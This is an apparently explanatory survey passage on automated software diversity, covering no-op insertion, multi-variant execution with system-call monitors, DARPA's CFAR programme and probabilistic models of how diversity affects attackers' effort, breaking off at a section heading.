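Homescu, Neisius and colleagues (2013), in *Profile-guided Automated Software Diversity*, measured how well do-nothing instructions worked in a set of standard test programs by counting the gadgets that were still at the same position in a variant as in the original. This table gives the average number of these gadgets per variant for four of the programs, first with a 50 per cent chance of a do-nothing instruction at each opportunity, then with a chance of 0 to 30 per cent that depended on how often the code ran.

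| Program | Gadgets in the original | Left at 50% | Left at 0–30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| lbm (fluid simulation) | 344 | 62 | 63 |
| astar (path-finding) | 1,362 | 17 | 59 |
| perlbench (Perl interpreter) | 43,065 | 25 | 26 |
| xalancbmk (XML processing) | 566,342 | 247 | 274 |

At the 0–30 per cent setting, 18 per cent of the gadgets survived in the smallest program, lbm, and 0.05 per cent in the largest, xalancbmk. But lbm had fewer surviving gadgets than xalancbmk, so the percentages alone make small programs look less secure than they are. In the 2015 article, Homescu and colleagues examined one program and found that many survivors were in standard start-up and shut-down code, which their tool had added unchanged. Varying that code as well should remove many of them.

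An attacker could also look for gadgets that several variants have in common. Among 25 variants of xalancbmk at the 0–30 per cent setting, about 109,500 gadgets were in the same place in at least two variants, but only 44 were in the same place in at least twelve. An attacker therefore has plenty of gadgets for an exploit that works on a few copies, but hardly any for one that works on about half of them.

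Homescu and colleagues also tried to build actual attacks on 25 variants of PHP, a program that runs code on web servers, using two tools that automatically assemble code-reuse attacks. No attack built for one variant worked on another, and neither tool could build an attack from the surviving gadgets. These results are better evidence than the gadget counts, though a skilled person might succeed where the tools failed.

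How much a gadget's position varies depends on how far into the program it is. At the 50 per cent setting, the insertion rules in the 2015 article imply that code 1,000 instructions into a program moves by about 900 bytes on average, with a standard deviation of 30 bytes. An attacker would have to choose among roughly a hundred plausible positions. Code only ten instructions in moves by about 9 bytes, with a standard deviation of 3, so its position is much easier to guess. Inserting a do-nothing instruction at every opportunity would make positions more predictable, because the only remaining choice is which kind to insert. The standard deviation after 1,000 instructions would fall to about 13 bytes.

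The 2015 article overstates the protection by treating the displacement of each gadget as independent and assuming that an attacker has to find every one separately. Each inserted instruction moves everything after it, so an attacker who finds one gadget has a good idea of where nearby ones are. Putting the functions in a random order as well would make it harder to use one gadget to find those in other functions.

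### How profiling reduces the slowdown

Programs typically spend about 90 per cent of their time in 10 per cent of their code. A do-nothing instruction in that busy part may run millions of times, but elsewhere it costs almost nothing. Homescu and colleagues therefore ran each program on sample data to count how often each piece of code was used, and inserted fewer instructions where the code was busiest. This is called profiling. For code that ran *x* times, the chance of inserting an instruction was

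*p*(*x*) = *p*_max − (*p*_max − *p*_min) × log(1 + *x*) ÷ log(1 + *x*_max),

where *x*_max is the count for the busiest code. Suppose that the chance ranges from 0 to 30 per cent and the busiest code ran a million times. Code that never ran gets the full 30 per cent, code that ran 1,000 times gets 15 per cent, and the busiest code gets none. Even the busiest code still moves, because of the instructions inserted before it.

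| Chance of inserting an instruction | Average slowdown |
|---|---|
| 50% everywhere | 8% |
| 30% everywhere | 5% |
| 25–50%, depending on use | 5% |
| 10–50%, depending on use | 3% |
| 0–30%, depending on use | 1% |

Profiling reduced the slowdown from 5 to 1 per cent when the highest chance was 30 per cent. The number of surviving gadgets rose only slightly in most programs, but in astar it was more than three times as high as at the uniform 50 per cent setting.

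The 2015 article reports a lower average slowdown of 5 per cent for the uniform 50 per cent setting, but it covers only 12 programs written in C, while the 2013 results cover 19 in C and C++. Slowdowns also varied widely among the 12, and one, a speech recognition program, ran 23 per cent slower. Program files grew by 4 to 23 per cent.

Franz had expected users to accept slowdowns of 5 to 15 per cent. Four years later, he, Larsen and their colleagues were less optimistic in a survey. They noted that the only defences of this kind in wide use had a negligible effect on speed, and cited an estimate that any other would have to slow programs by less than 5 to 10 per cent to be widely used. Profiling keeps the slowdown from do-nothing instructions well below that limit, so speed alone does not explain why software companies have not adopted them.

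### When to make the copies different

A compiler can vary a program before the company distributes it, or the customer's computer can vary it afterwards. Larsen and colleagues describe the main trade-offs.

| When | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling | Widest choice of changes; can protect the operating system too | The company pays for and stores many different files |
| Installing | Works without the source code; everyone downloads the same file | Changing the file invalidates its digital signature; errors in analysing the program may break it |
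| Loading | The file and its signature stay the same; the layout can change at every start | Extra work on the user's computer; programs may no longer be able to share one copy of a library in memory |
| Running | Covers code and data that the program creates as it runs | Can be slow |

Making copies different when a program is installed or loaded is difficult because a finished program file mixes instructions with data, and Cohen proved in 1993 that no method can always tell them apart. A tool that changes only the code it can reliably identify leaves the rest available to attackers. One such tool had almost no effect on speed, but removed only up to 80 per cent of gadgets, compared with up to 99.99 per cent for Homescu and colleagues' compiler. Other tools rely on guesses about which bytes are code, and a wrong guess may crash the program.

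Web browsers turn the JavaScript in web pages into processor instructions at run time, so those instructions must also be varied at run time. Larsen, Brunthaler and Franz describe a tool called librando that rewrites these instructions without changing the browser. It made highly dynamic JavaScript tests take 3.5 times as long on average, though the researchers noticed no difference in everyday browsing.

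The stages can also be combined. A compiler can prepare a program to rearrange itself whenever it starts, so that every customer receives the same file but runs it with a different layout. The compiler can record which bytes are code, so the program does not have to infer this at startup.

### Mistakes and leaks that variants do not stop

A race condition, in which two programs that use the same file interfere with each other, survives in every variant, as does a missing password check. Forrest and colleagues thought that compiler changes were unlikely to prevent race conditions.

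Variants also lose their protection if an attacker learns the layout, which can happen when a separate flaw makes a program reveal parts of its memory. A single leaked address reveals less than it does with ordinary address randomisation, but Larsen and colleagues describe an attack that collects the rest of the layout automatically. It uses JavaScript and a flaw in the browser to read the program's code from memory, then assembles an exploit for that copy. Making every copy different does not help here, because the attack does not need another copy to study.

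### Patches, crash reports and signatures

When a program crashes, it can send its maker a report with the address where it failed. The maker uses a single table to match that address to a line of source code, and counts similar reports to find the most common faults. If every copy is different, the same fault produces a different address in each report, and one table no longer works for every copy.

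Franz's solution was to generate each copy from a random number, called a seed. Anyone with the source code, the compiler and the seed can rebuild an identical copy. The maker can therefore translate a customer's crash report into the form an ordinary copy would have sent. But the seed has to be kept as secret as a password, because an attacker who obtained it could rebuild the victim's copy too.

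Seeds would also make patches possible. The customer's computer would send its seed and version number, and the maker would build the old and new versions with that seed and send back only the differences. For 100 million customers, building both versions would cost about $1.4 million per update at the lowest 2013 price. Sending everyone a complete new copy would halve the number of builds but make the downloads larger.

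Franz thought that unique copies would also make it harder for attackers to learn from patches. Attackers often compare a program before and after a patch to find the flaw it corrects, then attack people who have not installed it. A patch made for one customer's copy is of little use to someone who does not have that copy. However, an attacker who is also a customer would have both the old copy and the patch that fits it. The maker could use a new seed for each release, which would hide the correction among thousands of meaningless differences, but the patch might then be nearly as large as the whole program. Neither method hides corrections to open-source software, because anyone can read the changes in the source code.

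Identical files also let users check their downloads against a fingerprint, a short number that the developer calculates from the file and publishes. Franz acknowledged that this is impossible if every copy is unique. An app store can still sign each copy separately, but users then have to trust the store, because they cannot compare their copy with anyone else's. Unique copies also make distribution less efficient, since distribution networks normally keep the same popular file on many servers and send it to everybody nearby.

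Making every copy different also makes testing less certain. A program may contain a mistake that is harmless in the usual layout but causes a crash in another. Forrest and colleagues thought varying the layout could help developers find hidden faults, and that a program that survived random variation would deserve more trust. But if developers test only one representative copy, as Franz suggested, customers may be the first to encounter these faults.

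### Where developers have used it

In *Cyberdiversity*, published in the year of Franz's proposal, Kravvaritis, Mitropoulos and Spinellis (2010) compared program files and libraries on 214 computers. For 58 per cent of the Windows files they analysed, more than half of the copies were identical. The most common form made up less than a fifth of the copies for only 3.7 per cent of the files. The researchers thought most of the differences probably came from people having different releases of a program, not from deliberate diversification. The sample was small and they recruited some participants through Facebook, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

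Homescu and colleagues built and distributed varied copies of Firefox for their research, but the major app stores did not adopt Franz's proposal. Later deployments mostly gave everyone the same file and changed its layout on the user's computer.

In 2016 the Tor Project, which makes a browser for anonymous web use, added a tool called selfrando to its experimental "hardened" releases for Linux. Selfrando shuffles the browser's functions each time the browser starts, so every user can still have the same file. The Tor Project needs this so that outsiders can rebuild its files and confirm that nobody has tampered with them. The project discontinued the hardened releases in 2017, and selfrando did not become a standard part of the browser.

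OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers emphasise security, has had more lasting success. Since 2017 it has relinked its kernel in a new random order for each start. Each computer does this itself, using the same parts that the developers distribute to everyone.

A compiler has no information about a program's purpose, so it can only make small changes that are certain to preserve the program's behaviour. Language models, as in Galápagos (2024) and PatchyBFT (2026), can make larger changes, including to the algorithm. But somebody has to check each of these rewrites, whereas a compiler can insert do-nothing instructions without a separate proof for each copy.

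## Running several variants together to detect attacks

Randomising a program's layout protects it only while attackers do not know the layout. In *N-Variant Systems*, Cox, Evans and colleagues (2006) proposed a defence that works even if attackers know everything about the program. They ran two variants side by side and gave both the same input, so an attacker has to compromise both with that one input. They built the variants to make this impossible for some kinds of attack. John Knight, one of the researchers, had shown in a 1986 experiment how often separately written programs fail together.

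In multi-variant execution, an N-variant system copies each input to all the variants, and a monitor compares their behaviour and stops them if it differs. The monitor does not have to work out which variant is right, unlike the majority vote in N-version programming. An attack that might have stolen data shuts the service down instead, which Cox and colleagues counted as a success.

### The two properties behind the guarantee

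The first property is normal equivalence, which means that the variants stay in step on ordinary input. The same customer record may be at different addresses in two variants, but each variant's state must correspond to the state the original program would be in. Suppose the original is in state *S* and variant *v* is in the corresponding state *S*_v. Let *T* and *T*_v give the next state of each program after an input *p*, and let *C*_v translate the variant's state back into the original's. Then for every ordinary input,

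*C*_v(*T*_v(*S*_v, *p*)) = *T*(*S*, *p*).

The second property, detection, requires that any input in the chosen class of attacks that compromises one variant also make another do something the monitor can detect, such as crash. In symbols, if *T*_v(*S*_v, *p*) is a compromised state, then *T*_w(*S*_w, *p*) must be an alarm state for some other variant *w*.

Detection depends on normal equivalence because the variants must be in corresponding states when the malicious input arrives. If an attacker first uses a race condition to make their states diverge undetected, the next input might reach the vulnerable code in one variant while the other processes it harmlessly, and the monitor would not detect the attack.

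Cox and colleagues relied on informal arguments and on comparing the variants at certain points, rather than proving normal equivalence for a real server. They thought a full proof was unlikely to be feasible, and comparing the variants' entire memory after every instruction would have been far too slow. The guarantee is therefore exact only for an ideal system, and in a real system it also depends on the monitor having no exploitable flaws.

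### Two variants with no addresses in common

Suppose a computer has addresses from 0 to 9,999. Variant A uses only those below 5,000, and variant B only those from 5,000 up. Everything in B is 5,000 places higher than in A, so a piece of code at 1,200 in A is at 6,200 in B.

An attacker finds a buffer overflow and wants to make the program jump to that code. If the input contains the address 1,200, variant A jumps to the right place. Variant B has nothing at 1,200, so the operating system stops it with an error, and the monitor stops A too. If the input contains 6,200, B jumps to the right place and A crashes. No address works in both. The real prototype did the same in binary, with addresses that began with 0 in one variant and 1 in the other.

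Running variants together does not require a secret. An attacker who has the source code, both program files and a full list of addresses must still send the same address to two programs that need different ones. Guessing does not help either, so two layouts are enough, whereas a randomised program needs many possible layouts to make guessing difficult. *Security through Redundant Data Diversity*, by Nguyen-Tuong, Evans and colleagues, later applied the same approach to attacks that corrupt a program's data, again without secrets.

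Cox and colleagues also built a pair of variants to detect code injected by an attacker. They put a tag before every instruction, using 10101010 in one variant and 01010101 in the other. Just before an instruction runs, a checker removes the tag if it is correct and stops the program if it is wrong. An injected instruction cannot carry both tags, so it fails in at least one variant.

Researchers considered running the variants on two kinds of processor, but could not rule out attack code that worked on both. The winning entry in a 1984 programming contest was a string of numbers that ran as a valid program on two different computers.

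### Which attacks the variants detect

| What the attacker does | Separate addresses | Tagged instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies a complete address in the separated memory | Detected | Missed, unless the attack also adds code |
| Adds complete new instructions and runs them | Detected only if the attack needs such an address | Detected |
| Reuses code already in the program | Detected if the attack supplies its complete address | Missed |
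| Overwrites a neighbouring variable | Missed | Missed |
| Changes only the last part of an existing address | Missed | Missed |
| Exploits a missing password check | Missed | Missed |

An overflow into a neighbouring variable escapes detection because it depends on the distance between the two variables, which is the same in both variants. If the neighbouring variable stores whether the user is an administrator, the overflow changes it in both variants.

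Changing part of an address works for a similar reason. If the attacker can replace only the last three digits of an address, 1,200 might become 1,950 in variant A while 6,200 becomes 6,950 in variant B. Both new addresses are valid and point to the same code. Cox and colleagues thought attackers would usually have to supply the whole address.

Separating all the addresses also leaves each variant with only part of the address space. Volckaert, Coppens and De Sutter avoided this with Disjoint Code Layouts, which keeps the whole space available to the program but never puts code at the same address in two variants. That is enough to disrupt code-reuse attacks that supply complete addresses.

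Running different products together could detect some of the remaining attacks. Cox and colleagues suggested running two Apache variants with separate memory addresses alongside Microsoft's web server on Windows. The Apache pair would reliably detect one class of memory attack, and the Microsoft server might respond differently to an attack on Apache's program logic. But different products also respond slightly differently to harmless requests, so the monitor would have to distinguish these differences from signs of an attack. An earlier project with the same two web servers compared only the status codes of their responses, so it would have missed an attack that changed the contents of a page.

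### What the monitor does at each system call

Most monitors compare variants when they make a system call, a request to the operating system to do something such as read a file or send data. An attacker who controls a program usually needs system calls to do any damage outside it. Suppose two variants of a web server are about to read a visitor's request:

1. Variant A asks the operating system for up to 100 bytes from the network. The monitor intercepts the call and makes A wait.
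2. Variant B reaches its next system call, and the monitor intercepts that too.
3. The monitor checks that both variants have made the same call with equivalent arguments. A wants the data at address 1,200 and B at 6,200, which is fine because the two addresses correspond. If B had tried to open a file instead, the monitor would raise the alarm.
4. The operating system reads the data from the network once.
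5. The monitor gives both variants the same bytes and lets them continue.

Output works the same way. The server sends a page once, and only after both variants have asked to send the same contents. An attacker who controls only variant A cannot send out a stolen file this way, because variant B will not make the same request.

Some calls need special treatment. Each running program has an identification number, and the two variants would normally have different ones. Cox and colleagues gave both variants the first variant's number, then translated it back when a variant used it in a later call. They also blocked calls that start a new program, because the new program might run without variants. Apache did not need those calls, but other programs might.

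After an alarm, the monitor can restart a server that keeps no information between requests. Recovery is harder for a program that has built up data in memory, since one variant may have crashed and the other may be under the attacker's control. An attacker can also keep interrupting the service by resending the exploit.

### Why variants can disagree without an attack

In Cox and colleagues' first prototype, the variants ran on separate machines, so a web page that displayed the time could differ between them and cause a false alarm. Running them on one computer and sharing the results of system calls removed most such differences. The main remaining causes have their own remedies:

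| Cause | Why the variants differ | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Clocks and random numbers | Each variant gets its own value | Obtain one value and give it to all |
| Signals, which interrupt a program | The signal arrives when the variants are at different points | Hold the signal until they reach the same point |
| Threads, which let a program do several tasks at once | The tasks take turns in a different order | Record the order in one variant and impose it on the others |
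| Memory shared with other programs | The contents change between one variant's reading and the next | Restrict sharing |

The first remedy is complicated because the monitor must separately intercept processor instructions that supply the time or a random number without a system call.

Threads are a problem because they can make even sensitive system calls in a different order in each variant, as *Multi-Variant Execution of Parallel Programs* (2016) explains. A monitor that requires the same order will stop a program that isn't under attack. Shared memory can also let an attacker send different data to each variant, which would undermine the security argument. Most programs use another method when the monitor blocks shared memory.

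Some programs behave differently when their data is at different addresses. For example, a program might sort a list of objects by address and then print it. If a variant stores the objects in a different order, it prints a different list, and the monitor cannot distinguish this from an attack. Schelfhout, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Neutralizing Address-Sensitive Behavior in Multi-Variant Execution Systems*, tested 13 standard C programs and found that two diverged for this reason, one of them only under a stricter check that the researchers had added.

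Two out of 13 is a small sample, but the problem affects the attacks that the original address scheme missed. The variants need different data layouts to detect an overflow into a neighbouring variable, and these layouts make harmless disagreements more likely. Schelfhout and colleagues wrote a tool that compares the variants' memory and helps programmers find the cause of a disagreement. It can automatically dismiss an alarm when the variants differ only in a pair of addresses that point to corresponding objects. If the variants have already taken different paths through the program, somebody usually has to correct the code by hand.

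A monitor could instead ignore more differences. That would reduce false alarms, but an attacker could exploit any system call that the monitor no longer compared.

### Delay and hardware

Cox and colleagues measured an Apache web server on a computer with a single processor:

| Configuration | Response time under light load | Data served per second under full load |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary copy | 2.35 ms | 9.70 MB |
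| Two variants with separate addresses | 2.77 ms | 5.06 MB |
| Two variants with tagged instructions | 3.02 ms | 3.55 MB |

Under light load, visitors waited about 18 per cent longer when the server ran the variants with separate addresses. Under full load, the server delivered about half as much data because it did all the computing twice.

The 2006 monitor was part of the operating system's kernel. This made it fast, but an attacker who found a flaw in it could have taken over the whole computer. Orchestra, which researchers including Michael Franz published in 2009, ran the monitor as a separate program. This isolated the monitor better, but the processor had to switch between programs at every system call. Orchestra slowed Apache by 50 per cent.

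VARAN (2015) put the monitor inside the variants and let one of them run ahead of the others. It slowed Apache by only 2.4 per cent, but its developers intended it mainly for reliability. An attacker who controlled the leading variant could do damage before the others caught up.

*Secure and Efficient Application Monitoring and Replication* (Volckaert, Coppens and colleagues, 2016) describes ReMon, a monitor that combines the last two designs. A separate program checks sensitive system calls and makes all the variants wait. A smaller monitor inside each variant handles calls that can do little harm, such as asking for the time, and lets the leader continue. This reduced the average slowdown from 21.9 to 11.2 per cent on one set of parallel programs, and from 146 to 41 per cent on another set, which included programs that make many system calls.

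ReMon gives up a little security for its speed. The monitors inside the variants exchange results through an area of memory that an attacker must not find, and ReMon hides it at one of about 17 million positions in each variant. This part of the monitor therefore depends on a secret, although the defence against code reuse still does not.

The paper's most favourable figures, slowdowns of 0 to 3.5 per cent for web servers and similar programs, come from tests with a simulated network delay of 5 milliseconds, which hides much of the extra work. With that delay, ReMon slowed Apache by 2.4 per cent and another web server, nginx, by 0.8 per cent. On a fast local network, it slowed them by 34 and 194 per cent. Real visitors usually have delays longer than 5 milliseconds, so they might not notice the slowdown, but a company whose servers are already busy would.

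The test computer also had 16 processor cores, so the two variants could run on different ones. A second variant still needs its own memory and computing power. Vinck, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) point out in *Divide and Conquer* that two variants need twice as many free cores to avoid a severe slowdown. Multi-variant execution is therefore cheap only if an organisation already has idle processors and doesn't have to buy more.

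Some later systems spread the variants over several machines, as did Cox and colleagues' first prototype, which increased the response time from 0.2 to 2.9 milliseconds. *DMON* (2019) sends system calls between machines for comparison, and *dMVX* (2020) reduces the delay by checking harmless calls less strictly, much as ReMon does.

### DARPA's CFAR programme

In September 2014 DARPA, the American military's research agency, invited proposals for a programme called *Cyber Fault-tolerant Attack Recovery (CFAR)*, partly because processors had spare cores. On its *CFAR* page, DARPA notes that even smartphones had four cores by then, and suggests that software could use some of them for security. The programme aimed to protect existing military and civilian software without changing how people used it.

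Galois, a software research company, led one team. Washington Technology's *Galois wins $10M contract to develop defensive software systems* (2016) lists the company's partners as Trail of Bits, Immunant and the University of California, Irvine. The programme also helped fund ReMon.

*Double Helix and RAVEN* (Co, Davidson and colleagues, 2016) describes a system from another team, which included Knight, several of his co-authors from 2006, and Stephanie Forrest. Double Helix makes variants from compiled programs, so it can protect old software whose source code nobody has. RAVEN runs the variants together. The team also planned to replace a compromised variant with a new one without stopping the service.

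Eight months into the project, the system could handle only single-threaded programs. It detected test attacks of the kinds that its variants covered. In one test, the variants disagreed on harmless input because the original program contained an unknown bug that could make it read and write beyond the end of a buffer. The researchers had first assumed that Double Helix had broken the program, which had shown no sign of the bug when it ran alone.

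DARPA now lists CFAR as complete. The programme produced working research systems, and one of its most useful results was a warning about how to choose variants.

### How two good defences can fail together

If a random layout gives an attack a 1 in 100 chance of success, running two variants reduces the chance to 1 in 10,000 only if the attack's success against each is independent. Adding more randomness can make that figure badly wrong. *Composition Challenges for Automated Software Diversity* (Davis, Larsen and colleagues, 2018) describes combinations of techniques that an attacker could defeat even though each technique was sound alone.

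Galois' *Automated Software Diversity* gives an example of an attack on two variants with separate addresses. The code the attacker wants to run is at address 1,200 in variant A and 6,200 in variant B. In both, the return address is stored 40 bytes after the start of the buffer, so the same input overwrites it with the same value. That value can be the right address in only one variant, so the other crashes.

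Now suppose that the defender also shuffles the variables on the stack, to protect them from overflows. This moves the return address in variant B to 48 bytes after the start of the buffer. The attacker can now send both addresses in one input:

| Position in the input | Contents | Effect in variant A | Effect in variant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–39 | Filler | Fills the space before the return address | Fills most of that space |
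| 40–47 | 1,200 | Becomes the return address | Overwrites other data |
| 48–55 | 6,200 | Overwrites other data | Becomes the return address |

Each variant jumps to the code the attacker wants. If the other overwritten data does not cause a crash, both variants then make the same system calls and the monitor raises no alarm. The attacker needs to know the two distances, but the original guarantee was supposed to hold even against an attacker who knew everything.

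Cox and colleagues anticipated this danger in 2006. They advised that for each kind of attack, two of the variants should differ only in the feature that detects it. Combining *n* such features then takes *n* + 1 variants. In this example, the defender could keep variant A, add one with different code addresses but the same stack, and another with the same code addresses but a different stack. Variant A and the one with different code addresses would again read the same number as their return address, so at least one would crash.

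Galois similarly recommends "twin" variants with the same data layout but different code addresses. A third variant can store its data in reverse order, so that an overflow that reaches a particular variable in the twins moves away from that variable in the third. But the third variant needs more memory and another processor core.

The monitor must also compare the right data. One technique scrambles data with a different key in each variant, so that a value written by an attacker becomes a different meaningless value in each. With 64-bit keys, the attacker has only a tiny chance of producing a specific value. But if a program treats any nonzero number as proof that the user is an administrator, almost any value will work, and both variants will grant access. Galois therefore made the monitor compare the values themselves whenever the program used them to make a decision.

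### Attempts to make it practical

Vinck and colleagues wrote in 2025 that multi-variant execution had seen "little to no adoption in the real world". They blamed the extra hardware it requires and the frequent need for source code, either to make the variants or to remove harmless differences in their behaviour.

They proposed running variants only for the riskiest parts of a program. Most of the recent flaws in nginx, for example, were in its modules for MP4 video and HTTP/3, a newer protocol for web traffic. A server could run one copy most of the time and start comparing variants when it enters one of those modules. *sMVX* (Yeoh, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also protects only selected parts of a program.

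Before each switch to running several variants, the system has to bring them all into corresponding states. Vinck and colleagues built a prototype, FORTDIVIDE, and found that frequent switching could add more overhead than it saved. The approach also depends on predicting where the next flaw will be, since only one copy runs everywhere else.

*Divergent Multi-Version Execution (DME)* (2026) applies a similar idea to much smaller computers. To detect faults, it runs two differently arranged copies of a program on a microcontroller, the kind of simple chip used in industrial equipment. If a disturbance moves both copies forward by the same number of addresses, they arrive at different steps of the program, and comparing them reveals the error. One implementation needs only 8 kilobytes of memory, including 2 kilobytes for each copy.

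## Accidental faults and intelligent attackers

Experiments on separately written programs measured how often the programs fail together on random or typical inputs. This is a good measure of protection against accidents, because nobody deliberately picks the sensor reading that makes an aircraft's computer fail. An attacker, however, chooses inputs to cause a failure. Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, compare designing for such an opponent to programming a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

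### From reliability to security

The argument that design diversity protects against attackers as it does against accidents has four steps:

1. Separately written versions rarely fail on the same input.
2. An attack is an input that makes a program fail.
3. An exploit for one version will therefore rarely work on another.
4. A system made of several versions is therefore harder to attack than a single version.

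The first step is true of inputs that arrive in ordinary use. Suppose two versions fail together on 1 input in a million. A controller that receives one input an hour would meet such an input about once every 114 years. But an attacker who has copies of both programs and tries 1,000 random inputs a second would find one in about 17 minutes on average. Instead of guessing at random, attackers can also read the code to find inputs it handles badly.

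A program that rarely fails in ordinary use can still be vulnerable to attack. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program, for 16 years. Ordinary videos did not trigger it, and tests with huge numbers of random files had missed it. Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, found it by examining the code. The researchers doubted that an attacker could use the flaw to take control of a computer, but a specially made file could crash the program.

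The second step assumes that every failure is useful to an attacker, but most are not. Two versions might often give the same wrong answer without sharing an exploitable flaw, or share one even though they almost never fail together. Attackers may not need a fault in the program either. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) includes bribing or blackmailing staff among the possible attacks, and a second version of the software would not prevent those.

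Direct counts of vulnerabilities support the third step better than reliability experiments do. Han and colleagues, for example, found that only about 1 per cent of application flaws were shared by products that could replace each other. But attackers need only one shared flaw, and they can use it repeatedly until somebody fixes it.

Fred Schneider (2007), a computer scientist at Cornell University, makes a similar objection to relying on groups of servers that vote. The designers of these systems assume that one server's failure is unlikely to affect another. This assumption is reasonable for hardware in separate places, but an attack that works on one server will probably work on the others. He concludes that straightforward replication improves a system's tolerance of faults but not of attacks.

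Whether the fourth step holds depends on how many of the versions an attacker has to defeat.

### Probability and deliberate attacks

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, argue that probability applies to attacks, although some security specialists disagree because attackers act deliberately. They say engineers once made the same mistake about software. A program that fails on a particular input will fail on it every time, so its failures seemed too systematic for probability. But nobody knew which input would come next or which inputs would cause failures. Similarly, attackers don't know all of a system's flaws, and the owner, who may know the system better, doesn't know when or how the next attack will come.

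Time is a poor measure of security, because a computer that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach. Littlewood and colleagues proposed in 1993 to measure the attacker's effort instead, including money, working hours, skill and time spent studying another copy of the system. One possible measure is the average effort needed for a breach. To estimate the risk of a breach within a year, an owner would also have to estimate how much effort attackers will make in that time.

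They also identified attackers' ability to learn as a serious difficulty. Reliability engineers can often assume that a program's inputs follow a stable pattern, but attackers abandon methods that have failed, invent new ones and exchange information. An attacker can even sell a list of failed password guesses.

Littlewood and Miller's equation for two versions written by different methods also applies to security. Littlewood and Strigini use it for intrusion detectors, which are programs that look for signs of an attack. If θ_A(*x*) and θ_B(*x*) are the chances that detectors A and B miss attack *x*, and *Q*_A and *Q*_B are their averages over all attacks, the probability that both miss the next attack is

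*Q*_A*Q*_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Nobody can measure these chances for every possible attack. Littlewood and Strigini therefore suggest grouping attacks by type and measuring each detector's performance on each type. In this invented example, the attacks are split evenly between two types, and within each type the detectors miss attacks independently.

| Detectors | Type 1 attacks missed | Type 2 attacks missed | Average |
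|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| B | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| C | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| A and B together | 1% | 20% | 10.5% |
| A and C together | 6% | 4% | 5% |

A and B are the best detectors individually, but A does better paired with C, the worst, than with B, because C is good at catching the attacks A misses. The averages also depend on the mix of attacks, which the attackers control. If they discover that type 2 attacks get past A and B more often than type 1, they will stop using type 1, and the pair will miss 20 per cent of attacks instead of 10.5 per cent. When attackers can learn, performance against the type of attack that gets through most often is a safer guide than the average.

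The calculation requires detection rates for each type of attack and for conditions such as heavy network traffic. Most of the tests available in 2004 reported only averages, though one divided attacks into eight categories. Forecasting the attacks is harder. Littlewood and Strigini thought that vandalism by large crowds might produce enough data for forecasts, but that statistics would be nearly useless for predicting a single attack by a hostile government. They wanted designers to state their assumptions and compare designs consistently, which is possible even with rough estimates.

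### Attacking any one system or all of them

The internet's system for looking up addresses had 13 root servers and was meant to keep working as long as one did. Littlewood and Strigini use it to show how much the value of extra servers depends on the attack. If attackers have to guess a different password for each server, breaking into all 13 takes 13 times as much work as breaking into one. If the software on all of them has the same back door, breaking into the other 12 takes hardly any extra work. And if attackers can corrupt the whole system from one server, each extra server gives them another place to try.

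The next table shows how diversity affects the attacker's work in the best and worst cases for the defender. Suppose an exploit for a system is equally likely to take any time from 0 to 60 days to write, so the average is 30 days. Suppose also that work on one system does not help with another, and that the attacker knows which system is easiest to exploit.

| Number of different systems | Average work to defeat any one | Average work to defeat all |
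|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 days | 30 days |
| 2 | 20 days | 60 days |
| 4 | 12 days | 120 days |
| 10 | 5.5 days | 300 days |

With *k* systems, an attacker needs an average of 60/(*k* + 1) days to defeat the easiest and 30*k* days to defeat them all. An attacker who cannot tell which system is easiest gains nothing from the choice and needs 30 days on average to defeat one. If one exploit works on every system, defeating them all also takes 30 days on average.

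### An office, a voting server and a botnet

In an office that runs two operating systems, a thief who wants files that every computer can open has to defeat only one of them, so adding the second system reduces the thief's average work from 30 to 20 days. A saboteur who wants to stop all work has to defeat both, which raises the average to 60 days. The second system is therefore useful if the office is more worried about a complete stoppage than about theft. This trade-off resembles the one in the earlier portfolio calculation, where more systems meant more frequent but smaller losses.

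Schneier's worry that a mixed network is only as secure as its weakest part applies to thieves but not to saboteurs. In *Thoughts on Diversity and False Diversity*, Rich (2010) recommends a few standard setups for desktop computers, as a compromise between one and many. He contrasts this with the "false diversity" of a web application built from many languages and components. A flaw in any one of these often lets attackers take over the whole application, so the variety only gives them more flaws to choose from.

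The US Air Force faced a similar choice in 2007, when it planned to put almost the same software on all its new desktop computers. Experts at a workshop that year advised it to go ahead, according to *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008). Their main reason was that they believed many attacks exploit badly configured machines, and that specialists could secure one standard configuration better than many different ones. They had no figures on how common such attacks were, so they relied on an informed guess. They wanted automated diversification to protect the uniform machines against attacks on programming flaws. They also warned that a mixed network is easier to break into if its computers trust one another, and recommended limiting that trust.

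A replicated service can be better protected against one kind of attack and more exposed to another. Take the earlier design in which four servers vote and the service can survive the capture of one server, but not two. With the same assumptions about work as before, diversity has these effects:

| Attacker's goal | Four identical servers | Four different servers, easiest known | Four different servers, easiest unknown |
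|---|---|---|---|
| Read data that every server stores | 30 days | 12 days | 30 days |
| Capture two servers and defeat the vote | 30 days | 36 days | 60 days |

If the attacker knows which two servers are easiest to capture, using four different ones adds only six days to the work of defeating the vote. It also makes stealing data much easier. Schneider points out that replication itself is bad for confidentiality, because each copy of the data gives attackers another opportunity to steal it. Vogel and colleagues suggest regularly restarting the servers with newly generated variants, so that an attacker has to capture the second server before a new variant replaces the first.

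Somebody building a botnet, a collection of hijacked computers, wants as many machines as possible and has no particular victim in mind. Suppose an exploit costs $20,000 to write, the attacker can reach a million machines, and each hijacked machine is worth 10 cents. If all the machines run the same system, one exploit earns $100,000. If they are divided equally among four systems, each exploit earns $25,000, which still covers its cost. With ten systems, each exploit earns only $10,000 and is not worth writing.

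In this example, the attacker breaks even at five systems. Enough diversity can therefore stop the attack, although every machine still has an exploitable flaw. Automated diversification could be even more effective, because an attacker who needed a new exploit for every copy would earn 10 cents from each.

### Protection by secrecy and by structure

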